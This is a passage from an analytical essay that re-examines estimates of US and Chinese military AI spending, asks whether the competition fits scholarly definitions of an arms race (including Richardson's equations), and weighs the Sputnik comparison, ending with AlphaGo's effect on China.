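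The lower end of the Chinese range is an estimate of equipment purchases in 2020, and the upper end is a ceiling for research spending in 2018. These are different kinds of spending, so adding them makes more sense than treating them as two estimates of the same quantity. If research spending was between $0.3 billion and $2.7 billion, the total would be between $1.9 billion and $4.3 billion.

The Chinese figure also includes unmanned and autonomous vehicles, which the American figure leaves out. Fedasiuk and colleagues acknowledge this difference in a note and give a separate American figure of $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for these vehicles. The South China Morning Post printed both American figures in its article. Adding the two gives a US total of between $2.5 billion and $4.8 billion.

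The American figure of $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion also counts AI narrowly. It is close to the Pentagon's own AI line of $927 million, whereas Fedasiuk and colleagues found Chinese AI contracts by searching for broad keywords. Keyword counts of American research give much higher totals. A fair range for AI alone is $2 billion to $4 billion. With autonomy included, the total is about $5.8 billion a year in Konaev and colleagues' data and $7.9 billion in Cornillie's.

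| What the comparison includes | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| As published | $1.6bn–2.7bn | $0.8bn–1.3bn |
| Autonomy on both sides | $1.6bn–2.7bn | $2.5bn–4.8bn |
| Autonomy on both sides, Chinese purchases and research added together | $1.9bn–4.3bn | $2.5bn–4.8bn |
| Same, with American research counted by keyword | $1.9bn–4.3bn | $5.8bn–7.9bn |
| Chinese vehicle purchases removed, American AI research counted by keyword | $1.3bn–3.7bn | $2.0bn–4.0bn |

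China comes out clearly ahead only when the American figure excludes autonomy and the Chinese figure includes it. More consistent comparisons range from rough equality to an American lead of around two or three to one. None compares exactly the same kinds of spending, because the American keyword counts cover research requests and leave out most purchases.

China's military may have spent more on AI than public records show. No programme in those records is close to the size of Maven or the JAIC, each of which had a budget of around $200 million in fiscal 2020. The PLA may have had no comparable programme, but more likely its large programmes do not appear in public notices. The Pentagon also has secret AI projects, but it publishes far more about the rest of its budget, so the Chinese figures probably miss a larger share of total spending than the US figures do.

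Lower Chinese prices narrow the difference as well. Fravel and colleagues adjust for them by multiplying the whole defence budget by about 1.4. The same adjustment would raise the AI spending estimate from $1.9–4.3 billion to $2.7–6.0 billion. The right adjustment for AI is unknown, because engineers cost less in China than in the United States but advanced chips are no cheaper.

Spending could therefore have been "on par", but the numbers that Fedasiuk and colleagues compared don't establish this. Their more general conclusion, that the PLA spent low billions of dollars a year on AI, is better supported, though it also relies on spending that nobody has observed directly.

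### Wang's claim about budget shares

In July 2023 Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China's military was spending "one to two percent" of its budget on AI, while the Pentagon was spending between 0.1 and 0.2%, according to Defense One's *US is losing AI edge to China, experts tell lawmakers*. DefenseScoop reported his testimony as a warning that China was devoting a share of its military budget to AI roughly ten times that of the US.

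Wang's "two percent" claim about China rests on AI spending estimates by Fedasiuk and colleagues. In *The AI War and How to Win It*, Wang divides $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion by a Chinese defence budget of $178 billion in 2020, and $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion by a Pentagon budget of $693 billion. This gives 0.9 to 1.5% for China and 0.12 to 0.19% for the United States, so "two percent" exaggerates his own figure. The House Armed Services Committee's hearing record, *Man and Machine* (2023), lists the essay among the documents submitted.

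Much of the difference comes from the size of the two budgets. China's official budget was about a quarter as large as the American one, so if both militaries had spent the same amount on AI, China's share would have been almost four times as high. The rest comes mainly from the mismatch over autonomy. The table uses the midpoint of each range and corrects the comparison in two steps.

| Comparison for 2020 | PLA | Pentagon | Ratio |
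|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's figures | 1.2% | 0.15% | 8.0 |
| With American spending on autonomy | 1.2% | 0.53% | 2.3 |
| With broader totals for military spending on both sides | 0.85% | 0.47% | 1.8 |

The last row replaces China's official budget with SIPRI's estimate of $252 billion for 2020. For comparability, it also uses a broader US total of about $780 billion, assuming the Pentagon still accounted for 89% of US military spending. China may well have given AI a larger share of its military budget than the US did, but these figures suggest a share about twice as large, not ten times. They are still subject to all the uncertainty in the Chinese estimates.

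The defence analyst Paul Scharre put the American share much higher than Wang did, telling Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that AI made up roughly 1% of the Pentagon's budget. That is close to the 1.2% from the widest count for fiscal 2020, which includes autonomy.

Wang also had a commercial interest in the question. Scale AI was working with the Pentagon, and the essay calls for the Pentagon to move a quarter of its budget to "AI-enabled capabilities" by 2032. This interest does not make the calculation wrong, but members of Congress heard a precise comparison without the warnings that Fedasiuk and colleagues had attached to their figures.

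### Civilian AI that armies can use

*Why China's 'military AI budget' is irrelevant* (The Next Web, 2019), a response to Acharya and Arnold, rejects the whole idea of a military AI budget, arguing that "all AI is military AI". On this view, AI is a science, like electricity, rather than a product, like a tank, so once researchers have discovered a technique, anyone can use it for something else. Software that Alibaba develops to judge whether an outfit is fashionable could also help a missile find its target, whoever paid for the research.

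This is partly true because both militaries relied on commercial technology. A military can therefore get a lot from a small AI budget if private firms have already done the difficult work.

But adapting civilian software for military use costs money, and much military AI spending pays for this work, such as Project Maven's labelling of drone video. A computer cannot learn to recognise an enemy radar from online shopping data. Fedasiuk and colleagues found that the PLA had struggled to obtain the radar data it needed for some target-recognition systems, partly because it had so little combat experience. Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute told Congress at the 2023 hearing that China's huge collection of data on its own citizens gave it little military advantage, and that the United States had better military data.

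If all civilian AI counts as military, it has to count for both countries. Acharya and Arnold expected a comparison that included private investment to favour the United States, which had a larger venture capital market and stronger technology companies. They put China's total spending on AI research at $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion in 2018 and described it as similar in scale to American plans for fiscal 2020, which came to about $5 billion, with $4 billion for defence and nearly $1 billion for civilian agencies. Their paper does not support The Next Web's statement that China was probably outspending the United States on AI research overall.

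The objection is strongest as a warning that spending comparisons measure how much each military paid to develop and adopt AI, but not how much technology was available to it.

### Procurement since 2020

Newer records give a fuller picture of the PLA's AI suppliers but still do not show its total spending. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 contracts with a listed price were worth $535.5 million in total. Their average value was about $256,000, only slightly above the 2020 average of $240,000.

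If the unpriced contracts cost the same on average as the priced ones, the whole collection was worth about $730 million, or $365 million a year. That is roughly three times the annual value of the public contracts from 2020, but the two teams used different methods to find AI contracts, which may explain part of the increase. In the newer collection, the number of notices rose 20% between the last eight months of 2023 and the same months of 2024, and their value rose 12.5%.

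McFaul and colleagues found that state-owned companies received most of the money in 2023 and 2024, although private firms were still the most numerous suppliers. The 2020 records could give a different impression because most of the suppliers in them were young private companies. The table covers the 338 suppliers that won at least two contracts.

| Type of supplier | Known contract value | Average contract |
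|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | $242.9m | $747,340 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | $100.8m | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | $43.4m | $161,438 |

State-owned companies took 63% of the known contract value. China Electronics Technology Group alone won 90 contracts. Companies reporting no state ownership made up 243 of the 338 suppliers and won 764 contracts, more than either of the other two groups, but only iFlytek Digital won 20 or more. McFaul and colleagues relied on what the companies said about themselves, so some of these firms probably have undisclosed ties to the state.

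Private companies were competitive when they bid, winning 61% of the contracts for which the records show them bidding, compared with 63% for state-owned companies. The records list only the three best bids for each contract, so they omit many losing bids. Still, the similar success rates suggest that military-civil fusion had opened at least the smaller contracts to newcomers.

The PLA's requests for bids look much the same. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 of them from 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and allowed only three to six months for the work, and none was for a major weapons system. The PLA asked for software to find American ships and submarines, combine data from many sensors, create or detect deepfakes, and help commanders make decisions.

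Probasco and colleagues take the small budgets and short deadlines as a sign that the PLA was experimenting with prototypes. The PLA described some sensitive projects in surprising detail, probably to attract commercial firms that had not worked with it before. These firms are more likely than established arms makers to learn of jobs through public notices, so public requests may overrepresent small and experimental work. The PLA could be buying larger AI systems through classified contracts, which neither study covers.

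## Whether the competition was an arms race

Officials and journalists called almost any contest over AI between the United States and China an "arms race". Political scientists use the term more narrowly, for a particular pattern of military build-up. The spending figures for the 2010s fit that pattern poorly, but the two militaries' plans fit it better because each side acknowledged that it was studying the other closely.

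### What makes a build-up an arms race

*Arms Races* (Huntington, 1958) gives the classic definition of an arms race as "a progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or coalitions, resulting from "conflicting purposes or mutual fears". The increase can be in the number or quality of weapons, but it must result from interaction between the two sides. Huntington did not count the growth of the US Navy in the 1880s and 1890s as a race because the reasons for it were apparently unrelated to any other power. He listed thirteen races since 1840, each in a single kind of force (naval, land, air or nuclear). Two countries can therefore race in one kind of force while the rest of their spending continues as before.

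Colin Gray, a strategist, put more weight on speed. In his 1971 article *The Arms Race Phenomenon*, the parties to an arms race see themselves as adversaries, rapidly increase or improve their weapons, and shape their forces according to what the other side has done and may do next. In *Understanding the Arms Race* (1982), he found many of these features in the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union each regarded the other as its principal adversary and was "almost desperately attentive" to the other's arms programmes.

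In 1979, the political scientist Michael Wallace set a numerical threshold for how rapidly military spending must grow in an arms race, and *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021) relies on his definition. Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5% a year after inflation normal. By his definition, two or more countries in an arms race exceed 10% at the same time, and sometimes reach 20 or 25%. The growth must come from the rivalry rather than domestic causes, and the countries must have roughly comparable capabilities. Other scholars use different thresholds or none, but most expect some kind of abnormal increase.

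Together, these definitions set four conditions for an arms race: the rivals see each other as adversaries, they build up unusually fast, each reacts to the other, and what they build is arms.

Gray eventually gave up on the term. According to *A Misleading Metaphor* (Costlow, Peters and Balzer, 2023), he looked back on 25 years of research and concluded that nobody could define an arms race usefully or separate it from other kinds of strategic rivalry.

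### Modernisation, technology races and the security dilemma

Armed forces replace old equipment whether or not they have a rival, so the international relations scholar Barry Buzan proposed a spectrum from "maintenance of the military status quo" to arms racing, with a grey area between them. Andrew Tan describes the scheme in a book excerpted in Perlego's *The Arms Race*. Buzan warned that rapid innovation blurs the boundary, since a military may have to keep buying new kinds of equipment just to avoid falling behind. Wallace was stricter and did not count modernisation aimed at a particular competitor as an arms race unless spending jumped.

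In a technology race, countries compete to develop a technology and adopt it across their economies. Scharre's example is industrialisation. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany but grew by 7% in Russia, and the early industrialisers later turned their wealth into military power. Huntington described an older version, in which seventeenth-century governments accumulated money that they could convert into armies. He thought this was "in some respects" the equivalent of a modern arms race, but he reserved the term for competition in existing forces. By that definition, a contest for AI researchers, chips and companies is not an arms race, because it is over military potential.

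The security dilemma is broader still. In a 1978 article that Scharre quotes, Robert Jervis described it as a situation in which the means a state uses to increase its own security "decrease the security of others". This can happen even if neither side spends unusually fast. Some arms races don't begin with the dilemma. Huntington's "mutual fears" covers those that do, but countries with "conflicting purposes", such as rival claims to the same territory, may arm against each other without any misunderstanding. Scharre thinks the security dilemma describes military AI much better than an arms race does. He also cites Charles Glaser's point that arming can be sensible even if a competitor will respond. It becomes self-defeating when the response leaves the first country no safer than before and both have spent more.

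### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, expressed the idea of mutual reaction mathematically in 1919. Let *x* be one country's military spending and *y* its rival's:

*dx/dt = ky − ax + g*

*dy/dt = lx − by + h*

The left-hand side of each equation is the rate at which a country's spending changes. In the first equation, *ky* is the country's reaction to its rival, so *x* rises faster the more the rival spends. The term *ax* is the burden of the country's own spending, which holds back further increases. The constant *g* stands for grievances that would lead the country to arm even against a rival with no weapons, and it would be negative if there were goodwill instead. The letters *l*, *b* and *h* are the corresponding constants for the other country.

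If *ab* is greater than *kl*, meaning the burdens outweigh the reactions, spending settles at *x* = (*kh* + *bg*) / (*ab* − *kl*), with a matching formula for *y*. If *kl* is greater than *ab* and both countries have grievances, spending grows without limit.

Suppose two identical countries each spend $50 billion, with a grievance constant of $20 billion a year and a burden coefficient of 0.4. If each has a reaction coefficient of 0.2, each country's spending rises in the first year by 0.2 × 50 − 0.4 × 50 + 20, or $10 billion. With a reaction coefficient of 0.5, it rises by $25 billion. The table repeats the calculation for each year.

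| Year | Each country's spending, weak reaction (0.2) | Each country's spending, strong reaction (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50bn | $50bn |
| 1 | $60bn | $75bn |
| 2 | $68bn | $103bn |
| 3 | $74bn | $133bn |
| 5 | $84bn | $203bn |
| 10 | $95bn | $448bn |

Spending levels off near $100 billion each for the countries that react weakly, while those that react strongly add more money every year. In both pairs, spending at first grows much faster than Wallace's threshold, so a few years of fast growth cannot show whether a race is under way.

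The equations also cover a country that ignores its rival. In that case *k* is zero and spending settles at *g*/*a*. If that level rises with the size of the economy, spending will rise too, whatever the rival spends.

In Richardson's model, countries react automatically and cannot negotiate or find a cheaper way to answer a threat. Richardson also believed that unstable arms races had to end in war. J.-C. Lambelet, in another essay that Perlego excerpts, objected that a country's failure to keep up with its rival has sometimes made war more likely.

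### How fast the two countries were arming

Total military spending in the 2010s did not meet Wallace's test. China's grew by about 7% a year after inflation, faster than his normal range but short of 10%. American spending fell until 2017. The two countries increased their spending at the same time only at the end of the decade, each by roughly 5% in 2019.

Several narrower categories grew much faster:

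| Spending | Period | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| US military expenditure | 2010–2017 | −3.5% |
| US military expenditure | 2017–2019 | about 4% |
| Chinese military expenditure | 2010–2019 | 7% |
| Chinese equipment spending, Robertson's estimate | since 2010 | 10% |
| Pentagon research and development* | 2017–2019 | 14% |
| Pentagon AI contracts, Govini's count* | fiscal 2012–2017 | 14.5% |
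| Pentagon's own AI line* | fiscal 2016–2020 | about 11% |

*\*Not adjusted for inflation.*

China's equipment spending and the Pentagon's research spending come closest to the pace of an arms race. But these are different kinds of spending, and the American surge had lasted only two years by 2019. China's equipment budget grew because the whole defence budget grew and equipment took a larger share of it. These figures suggest that both countries were putting more effort into the quality of their weapons by the end of the decade, which would put them in Buzan's grey area.

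Scharre argued that US military spending on AI was "nowhere near large enough" for an arms race because it was such a small share of the defence budget. He cited a Bloomberg Government estimate of $5 billion for AI research in fiscal 2020, about 0.7% of a budget of more than $700 billion. That share is about right, since every count of AI alone comes to less than 1%. But Wallace's definition of an arms race depends on growth, and spending on any new technology starts small. A naval race might also have looked minor in its first year compared with a country's total military spending.

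The Pentagon's spending on AI grew fast enough to pass Wallace's threshold. This is weak evidence of a race, because new technologies usually grow quickly from a low base and officials had some freedom over which projects to call AI. There is also no comparable Chinese series, because estimates of the PLA's AI spending cover single years and use different methods. Nobody can say how fast that spending grew in the 2010s or whether it grew at the same time as the Pentagon's. Scharre's conclusion is sounder than his test, because total military spending did not grow fast enough to indicate an arms race.

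### Whether each side was reacting to the other

By the late 2010s, each military openly treated the other as an adversary. PLA leaders called the United States a "strong enemy", and in January 2018 the Pentagon made competition with China and Russia its first priority.

Chinese and American planners were also watching each other. According to The Conversation, China's approach to military AI drew heavily on its assessment of American programmes, above all the Third Offset. On the American side, Robert Work warned at the opening of the China Aerospace Studies Institute that letting US technical superiority "erode too much" would undermine conventional deterrence, as Defense One's *The International-Relations Argument Against Killer Robots* (2015) reports.

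The order of events only partly supports calling the competition an arms race. The Pentagon announced the Third Offset shortly before intelligentization entered China's defence white papers, but a PLA strategy text had already mentioned intelligent weapons in 2013. China's national AI plan came out less than three months after Work created Project Maven, too soon for a plan of that size to have been a response. The Pentagon first used Maven in the campaign against ISIS.

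The two sides also did not always respond to a military threat by building the same kind of weapon. Hagel turned to robotics and autonomy in response to Chinese submarines, aircraft and long-range missiles. Some PLA writers worried that American AI would overwhelm China's air defences and command posts. Huntington's definition allows for this kind of exchange, because the two sides' preparations must be connected but need not be identical.

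China's military spending stayed close to 1.7% of GDP throughout the decade. A government that gives its armed forces a steady share of a growing economy will produce the same figures whether or not it has a rival. In Richardson's terms, this is the case where *k*, the response to a rival's arms, is zero.

American military spending fell between 2010 and 2015, while China's rose slightly as a share of GDP, from 1.73% to 1.78%. When American spending rose again in 2018 and 2019, China's share was lower, at 1.67% and 1.68%. If China had been adjusting its budget to match America's, its share should have fallen in the first period and been higher in the second.

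A reaction to China is just as hard to find in total American military spending. After inflation, American spending fell over the decade by slightly more than Chinese spending rose. Richardson's equations fit this only if the American reaction was weak or something else outweighed it. Congress's attempt to reduce the deficit had the same effect as a larger burden term in the equations, and the withdrawals from Iraq and Afghanistan removed a reason for spending that was unrelated to China.

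The United States may still have affected Chinese spending. Chinese leaders may have kept the military's share of GDP steady partly with the United States in mind, and rivalry could also help explain why more of the budget went to equipment. Gray warned in 1971 that external and domestic reasons for arming are extremely difficult to separate in practice. He added that a competitor probably cannot ignore a build-up just because he thinks it has domestic causes.

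Even the Cold War rivals reacted to each other less neatly than the arms race metaphor implies. Costlow and colleagues cite a classified study that Fritz Ermarth and Thomas Wolfe completed for the RAND Corporation in 1973. It found that the superpowers responded to each other slowly and intermittently, and in ways too varied for any general theory to cover. A history that the secretary of defense commissioned in 1974 reached a similar conclusion in 1981. Costlow and colleagues use these findings to reject the term "arms race" altogether. They also want the United States to be free to enlarge its nuclear forces, and fear of an arms race is one of the main arguments against doing so.

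The Cold War counts as an arms race even though the two sides reacted only loosely to each other, so loose reactions alone cannot rule out an arms race in the 2010s. The two periods differ more in what the countries built. During the Cold War the United States could make thousands of plutonium cores for nuclear weapons in a year. Neither country's AI programmes of the 2010s involved production on anything like that scale.

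### Whether AI counts as an arm

Many critics of the phrase objected to the word "arms" more than to "race". Elsa Kania, who studies the Chinese military, argued in Defense One's *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (2018) that AI is neither a weapon nor a single technology. Its likely military uses included network defence, electronic warfare, logistics and the analysis of video. She also thought the phrase left out most of what was important about AI, such as its effects on jobs and economic growth, and the extensive cooperation between American and Chinese researchers.

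James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, also argues that "arms race" is a poor description of AI competition. In earlier races, people could count battleships or missiles to see who was ahead. AI has no such measure, and companies seeking profits do most of the competing. Lewis notes that nobody spoke of an "internet arms race" 25 years ago, although the internet changed a great deal.

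Civilian uses do not rule out an arms race, however. Nuclear physics produced power stations as well as bombs, and the competition in bombs was still an arms race. A better engine can make a fighter aircraft more dangerous even though it is not itself a weapon, and Huntington's definition includes improvements in quality. AI should therefore count to the extent that militaries were using it to improve their weapons.

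Some military AI projects were for weapons. Axios' *Avoiding the AI weapons race* reports that the leading countries in AI research were all developing weapons that handed more of the killing process to computers. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, saw "clear signs of the start of an AI arms race". About a third of the PLA's AI contracts in the 2020 records were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles. But the best-documented American projects of the 2010s sorted drone footage, predicted helicopter faults and helped with disaster relief. These uses can make a military more effective, but calling most of them arms is a stretch.

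*Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution* (Mecklin 2019) reports a broader objection from Heather Roff, a researcher at the University of Cambridge. She thought the contest over AI was not an arms race, because countries were competing to develop and use the technology throughout their economies, not only for war. She also feared that describing it in military terms could increase the rivalry. The cyberspace scholar Chris Demchak agreed that the term was wrong but was more worried about the competition itself. She thought China's rise to the top in cyber technology could profoundly disrupt the global order.

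Roff is right about the economy-wide contest, but her argument does not settle whether there was a military arms race. Two militaries could be racing to build AI-enabled weapons while their countries' companies competed peacefully in everything else. Kania's title is consistent with this, since something that is "more than" an arms race may still include one. Kania acknowledged that there was "clearly" military competition between the great powers and that its risks were real.

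In *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, Pascal and Hwang (2019) asked what the countries were supposed to be racing towards. Machine learning is a large set of methods for tasks as varied as recognising objects and composing music, and they doubted that a country could "win" at it. They did not regard AI as a strategic weapon, and expected it to bring only incremental improvements to drones, existing equipment and battlefield awareness for the foreseeable future. They still wanted the United States to stay ahead in military AI while holding talks with China on safety and nuclear command.

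Arms races have never had a finish line, so the lack of one is a weak objection to calling the competition an arms race. Huntington described arms races as struggles over the balance of power, in which each side wants a better position relative to the other. The forecast of incremental change was reasonable for the systems of 2019 but has become harder to defend since Maven grew from a video tool into a general data system.

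### The argument that a race had begun

In 2015 AI and robotics researchers published an open letter on autonomous weapons, in which they described the key question as whether to start a global AI arms race or prevent one. Geist (2016) replied in *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race* that a race was already under way and could no longer be prevented. AI research had been connected with defence work for decades. In his view, a ban on autonomous weapons would not be enough, because in some of the riskiest military uses of AI, the AI does not itself select or attack targets. He wanted AI researchers to develop a security culture, keep track of new weapons technology and build the basis for "Track II" diplomacy, unofficial talks between experts that could prepare the way for arms control.

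The long connection between AI and defence is a poor reason to call the competition an arms race. An arms race requires some departure from the usual pattern, and if armed forces had been funding AI research since the Cold War, their interest in 2016 could just as well have been normal. Geist's point about the limits of a ban is stronger, and it holds whether or not the competition is called an arms race. Software that recommends targets to a commander or warns of an incoming attack could contribute to a disastrous decision without controlling a weapon.

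Michael Griffin, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said in 2018 that there might be an AI arms race but that the United States was "not yet in it". He wanted more investment in AI.

Crispin Rovere, an Australian public servant and professional poker player, made the boldest case for the term in *Why the Artificial Intelligence Race Is an Arms Race* (2020). He began with AI's victories in games. AlphaGo beat a leading human player at Go in 2016, and its successor AlphaZero taught itself chess from the rules alone and beat the best chess program. Players can see the whole board in both games, but by 2019 AI systems were also beating top professionals at poker, where players cannot see each other's cards.

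Rovere thinks war differs from poker only in its level of detail. In Rovere's scenario, a Chinese government that wanted to displace the United States could give an AI system everything it knew about American forces, budgets and alliances. The system would run trillions of simulations to find the best way to invest against American weaknesses. In wartime, AI would make nearly all military decisions, and the side with the slightly worse system would lose every battle.

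Rovere's own examples do not support that last claim. In the chess match he describes, AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games and drew the other 72, so a clearly better system still drew most of its games. A strong poker player, human or machine, has only a small advantage in any one hand and needs many hands for it to show. War is also harder to simulate than chess. AlphaZero could practise against itself because it knew the exact rules of chess, but no planner knows all the rules of a war over Taiwan, or how an ally or a frightened government would behave in one.

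Rovere's argument contains a better one, which fairly challenges definitions based on spending. If a modest advantage in software could decide a war, budgets would be a bad way to detect an arms race, because the most important improvements might cost very little. This shows why two countries might race, but evidence that they were racing would still have to come from what their militaries built and how quickly.

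### Risks that do not depend on the term

Scharre rejected the label "arms race" but still saw a danger, mainly in the speed of machine decisions. If one military lets machines make decisions faster than people can, its opponents may feel forced to do the same, even if the machines decide badly. Robert Work had raised this problem in 2016, when he asked how the United States should respond if competitors went "to Terminators" whose decisions were fast but bad. If every side relied on such machines, commanders could lose the ability to limit or end a war. Scharre compared this with automated trading, which has contributed to sudden crashes in financial markets. Regulators can halt trading when prices move too quickly, but no authority could halt fighting between two armies in the same way.

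Biologists also speak of arms races, for example between predators that become faster and prey that become faster in response. Scharre accepts the phrase in this looser sense. Two militaries could go through many rounds of automation and end up with the same balance of power and less control over their weapons, without spending enough to meet Wallace's definition of an arms race.

He also feared that militaries would cut back on testing to field AI before a competitor. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under pressure from a funding deadline, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. The same condition caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members. The Osprey is good evidence that militaries take shortcuts, but because the pressure did not come from a foreign rival, it is little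 help in judging how much competition with China would add to the problem.

### What growth in the 2020s changes

American leaders have since adopted the language of a race more openly. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, said that military AI "is going to be a race" in which "speed wins", according to Lawfare. For fiscal 2020, the Pentagon's budget summary listed $4.6 billion for AI and for unmanned and autonomous systems together. Its request for fiscal 2027 has $112.5 billion for AI, joint command systems and autonomous systems, of which $85 billion depends on a separate bill. The remaining $27.5 billion is about six times the 2020 figure, an average increase of 29% a year. The categories are not identical, and the 2027 figure is a request rather than actual spending, but growth at that rate is well above Wallace's threshold.

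The rest of the evidence has changed less. Between 2016 and 2025, total military spending grew after inflation by about 5.5% a year in China and 1.2% in the United States. The PLA's public AI contracts are still small, and nobody knows how much larger its total AI spending is. In his interview with Rodriguez, Scharre again rejected the term "arms race" and described an "adoption competition" over which military's organisational culture could put AI to use. He also estimated that AI takes up about 1% of the defence budget. That estimate would need revising if Congress approved the whole 2027 request, which equals almost 12% of all American military spending in 2025.

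This does not make the spending of the 2010s an arms race, but it could change how historians describe the decade. Scholars usually date arms races in retrospect. Huntington starts the naval race between Britain and Germany in 1898, eight years before Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which gave its name to the type of battleship most associated with that race. A future historian might likewise date a race in military AI from 2017 or 2018, when Maven, China's national plan and the new American defence strategy appeared within nine months of one another. That date would be convincing only if Chinese records showed that the PLA's AI programmes also expanded quickly in the following years, and that its planners expanded them in response to American actions.

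## The Sputnik and missile gap comparisons

Americans who discussed AI competition with China often compared it to two episodes of the late 1950s. Those who wanted a larger national effort cited the Soviet satellite Sputnik, while those who suspected exaggeration cited the missile gap, the mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Both alarms began with the same Soviet rocket, the R-7, which flew as the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) two months before it put Sputnik into orbit in October 1957.

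### Sputnik and the American response

Sputnik's weight worried specialists most, because a rocket that could lift a heavy satellite could also carry a nuclear warhead a long way. NASA's history of the period quotes a military official at a spaceflight congress who thought that 18 pounds would put the Soviets ahead, and added, "if it weighs 180 pounds, I'm scared!" Sputnik weighed 184 pounds, while the main satellite that the United States was preparing would weigh about 21.

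Sputnik's launch surprised the public but not the US government. In May 1955, a National Security Council paper on American satellite policy noted that Moscow had a new commission on interplanetary communications. By 1957, US intelligence expected the Soviets to put a satellite in orbit before the end of the year, as Ryan and Keeley showed in *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (2017), an article in the CIA's journal.

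The United States could probably have launched a satellite before the Soviet Union. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *What Eisenhower Did Not Reveal*, Wernher von Braun's Army rocket team could have put one into orbit in January 1957, but President Eisenhower forbade it. He wanted other countries to accept satellites flying over their territory so that American spy satellites could do so later, and a propaganda coup might have spoiled this. Sputnik then crossed many borders without a diplomatic protest. NASA quotes Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, as saying four days after the launch that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally".

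Eisenhower could not explain any of this without revealing a secret programme. The Eisenhower Presidential Library's *Sputnik and Space Race* describes widespread fear that a country that could launch satellites could also launch nuclear missiles. Not everyone panicked on the first night. Some people went outside to look for a moving light, and others stayed in to watch a new television comedy. The alarm grew over the next two months, as the Soviet Union sent a dog into orbit in November and the first American attempt to launch a satellite exploded on its launch pad in December. Lyndon Johnson, then the Senate majority leader, warned that whoever won the race for outer space would have "total control over the earth".

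The US government responded to Sputnik within a year. In February 1958 the Pentagon created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), now called DARPA. In July Congress approved a civilian space agency, NASA, which opened in October. In September the National Defense Education Act provided roughly $1 billion over four years for student loans, graduate fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. Fear after Sputnik explains why these measures came so quickly, but NASA's design also followed cautious space policies that Eisenhower had adopted before the launch.

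### What counts as a Sputnik moment

Judging by the original, a Sputnik moment has four parts. A rival does something that everyone can see. It comes as a surprise. People conclude that their country has fallen behind, whether or not it has. The country then makes a large national effort to catch up.

The original does not fit this pattern perfectly. The surprise was only public, and the lag was narrow. Soviet rockets could lift much more, but the United States launched its own satellite less than four months after Sputnik. Later uses of the phrase fit less well:

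| Claimed Sputnik moment | Visible feat by a rival | Surprise | Lag | National response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet satellite, for the US, 1957 | Yes | For the public | In heavy rockets | ARPA, NASA and the education act |
| Chinese clean energy and computing, for the US, 2011 | Several small ones | Little | In some industries | Little new money |
| AlphaGo, for China, 2016–2017 | Yes, by a company | Yes | Yes | National AI plan, partly under way already |
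| China's AI plan, for the US, 2017 | No, only goals | For people who did not follow Chinese policy | Mostly feared for the future | Gradual |

Barack Obama said "This is our generation's Sputnik moment" in his State of the Union address of January 2011, before the phrase was linked to AI. He noted that China had the world's largest private solar research facility and its fastest computer, and he asked for more money for biomedical research, information technology and especially clean energy. Neither Chinese achievement had shocked the public. Obama was invoking the response to Sputnik as proof that government investment in research and education could pay off. Congress instead passed spending limits that August in the Budget Control Act.

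### AlphaGo as China's Sputnik moment

Go is an ancient Chinese board game in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. It has too many possible positions for a computer to search them all, and many experts had expected human champions to stay ahead for another decade. DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, trained its program AlphaGo on about 30 million positions from human games and then had it play against versions of itself. One neural network suggested promising moves, another estimated which side was winning, and a search program used both to look ahead.

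AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. An improved version beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in the world, by three games to none in Wuzhen, in eastern China, in May 2017.

Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who invests in Chinese technology companies, did most to popularise the comparison. In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, he called the matches China's Sputnik moment and reported that more than 280 million people in China had watched the first one. He wrote that the matches set off an AI fever among investors, entrepreneurs and officials. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI similarly told the New York Times in 2017 that Lee Sedol's defeat had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians.

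Elsa Kania, a specialist on China's military, reported in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that the Seoul match had also prompted high-level seminars in the PLA. Chinese strategists have long treated Go as a model of strategy, so the machine's win suggested to them that AI might one day help to command a war, as well as sort pictures or steer drones.

The evidence that AlphaGo led to China's national AI plan of July 2017 is suggestive but incomplete. It consists mainly of statements by Lee and the two professors, and the order of events. Lee emphasized that the plan appeared less than two months after Ke Jie's defeat, but that is too little time for a government to draft a strategy covering research, industry, education and law. If a match influenced the plan, it was the one in Seoul, sixteen months before the plan appeared.

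China's government was interested in AI before either AlphaGo match. The PLA had written about intelligent weapons in 2013, and in July 2015 the State Council named AI as one of eleven priorities in a programme to spread internet technology through the economy. In October 2016, while Chinese officials were considering their own strategy, the White House published a national plan for AI research, which gave those officials another reason to act. AlphaGo probably made AI more urgent and easier to explain to politicians. China might well have produced a national plan without it, though perhaps a later or less ambitious one.

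Even so, the Seoul match fits the definition better than anything else in the table except Sputnik. It was public and surprising, China had no program of equal strength, and a national effort followed. The main difference from Sputnik is that the feat was achieved by a private company rather than a rival government.

### China's plan as America's Sputnik moment

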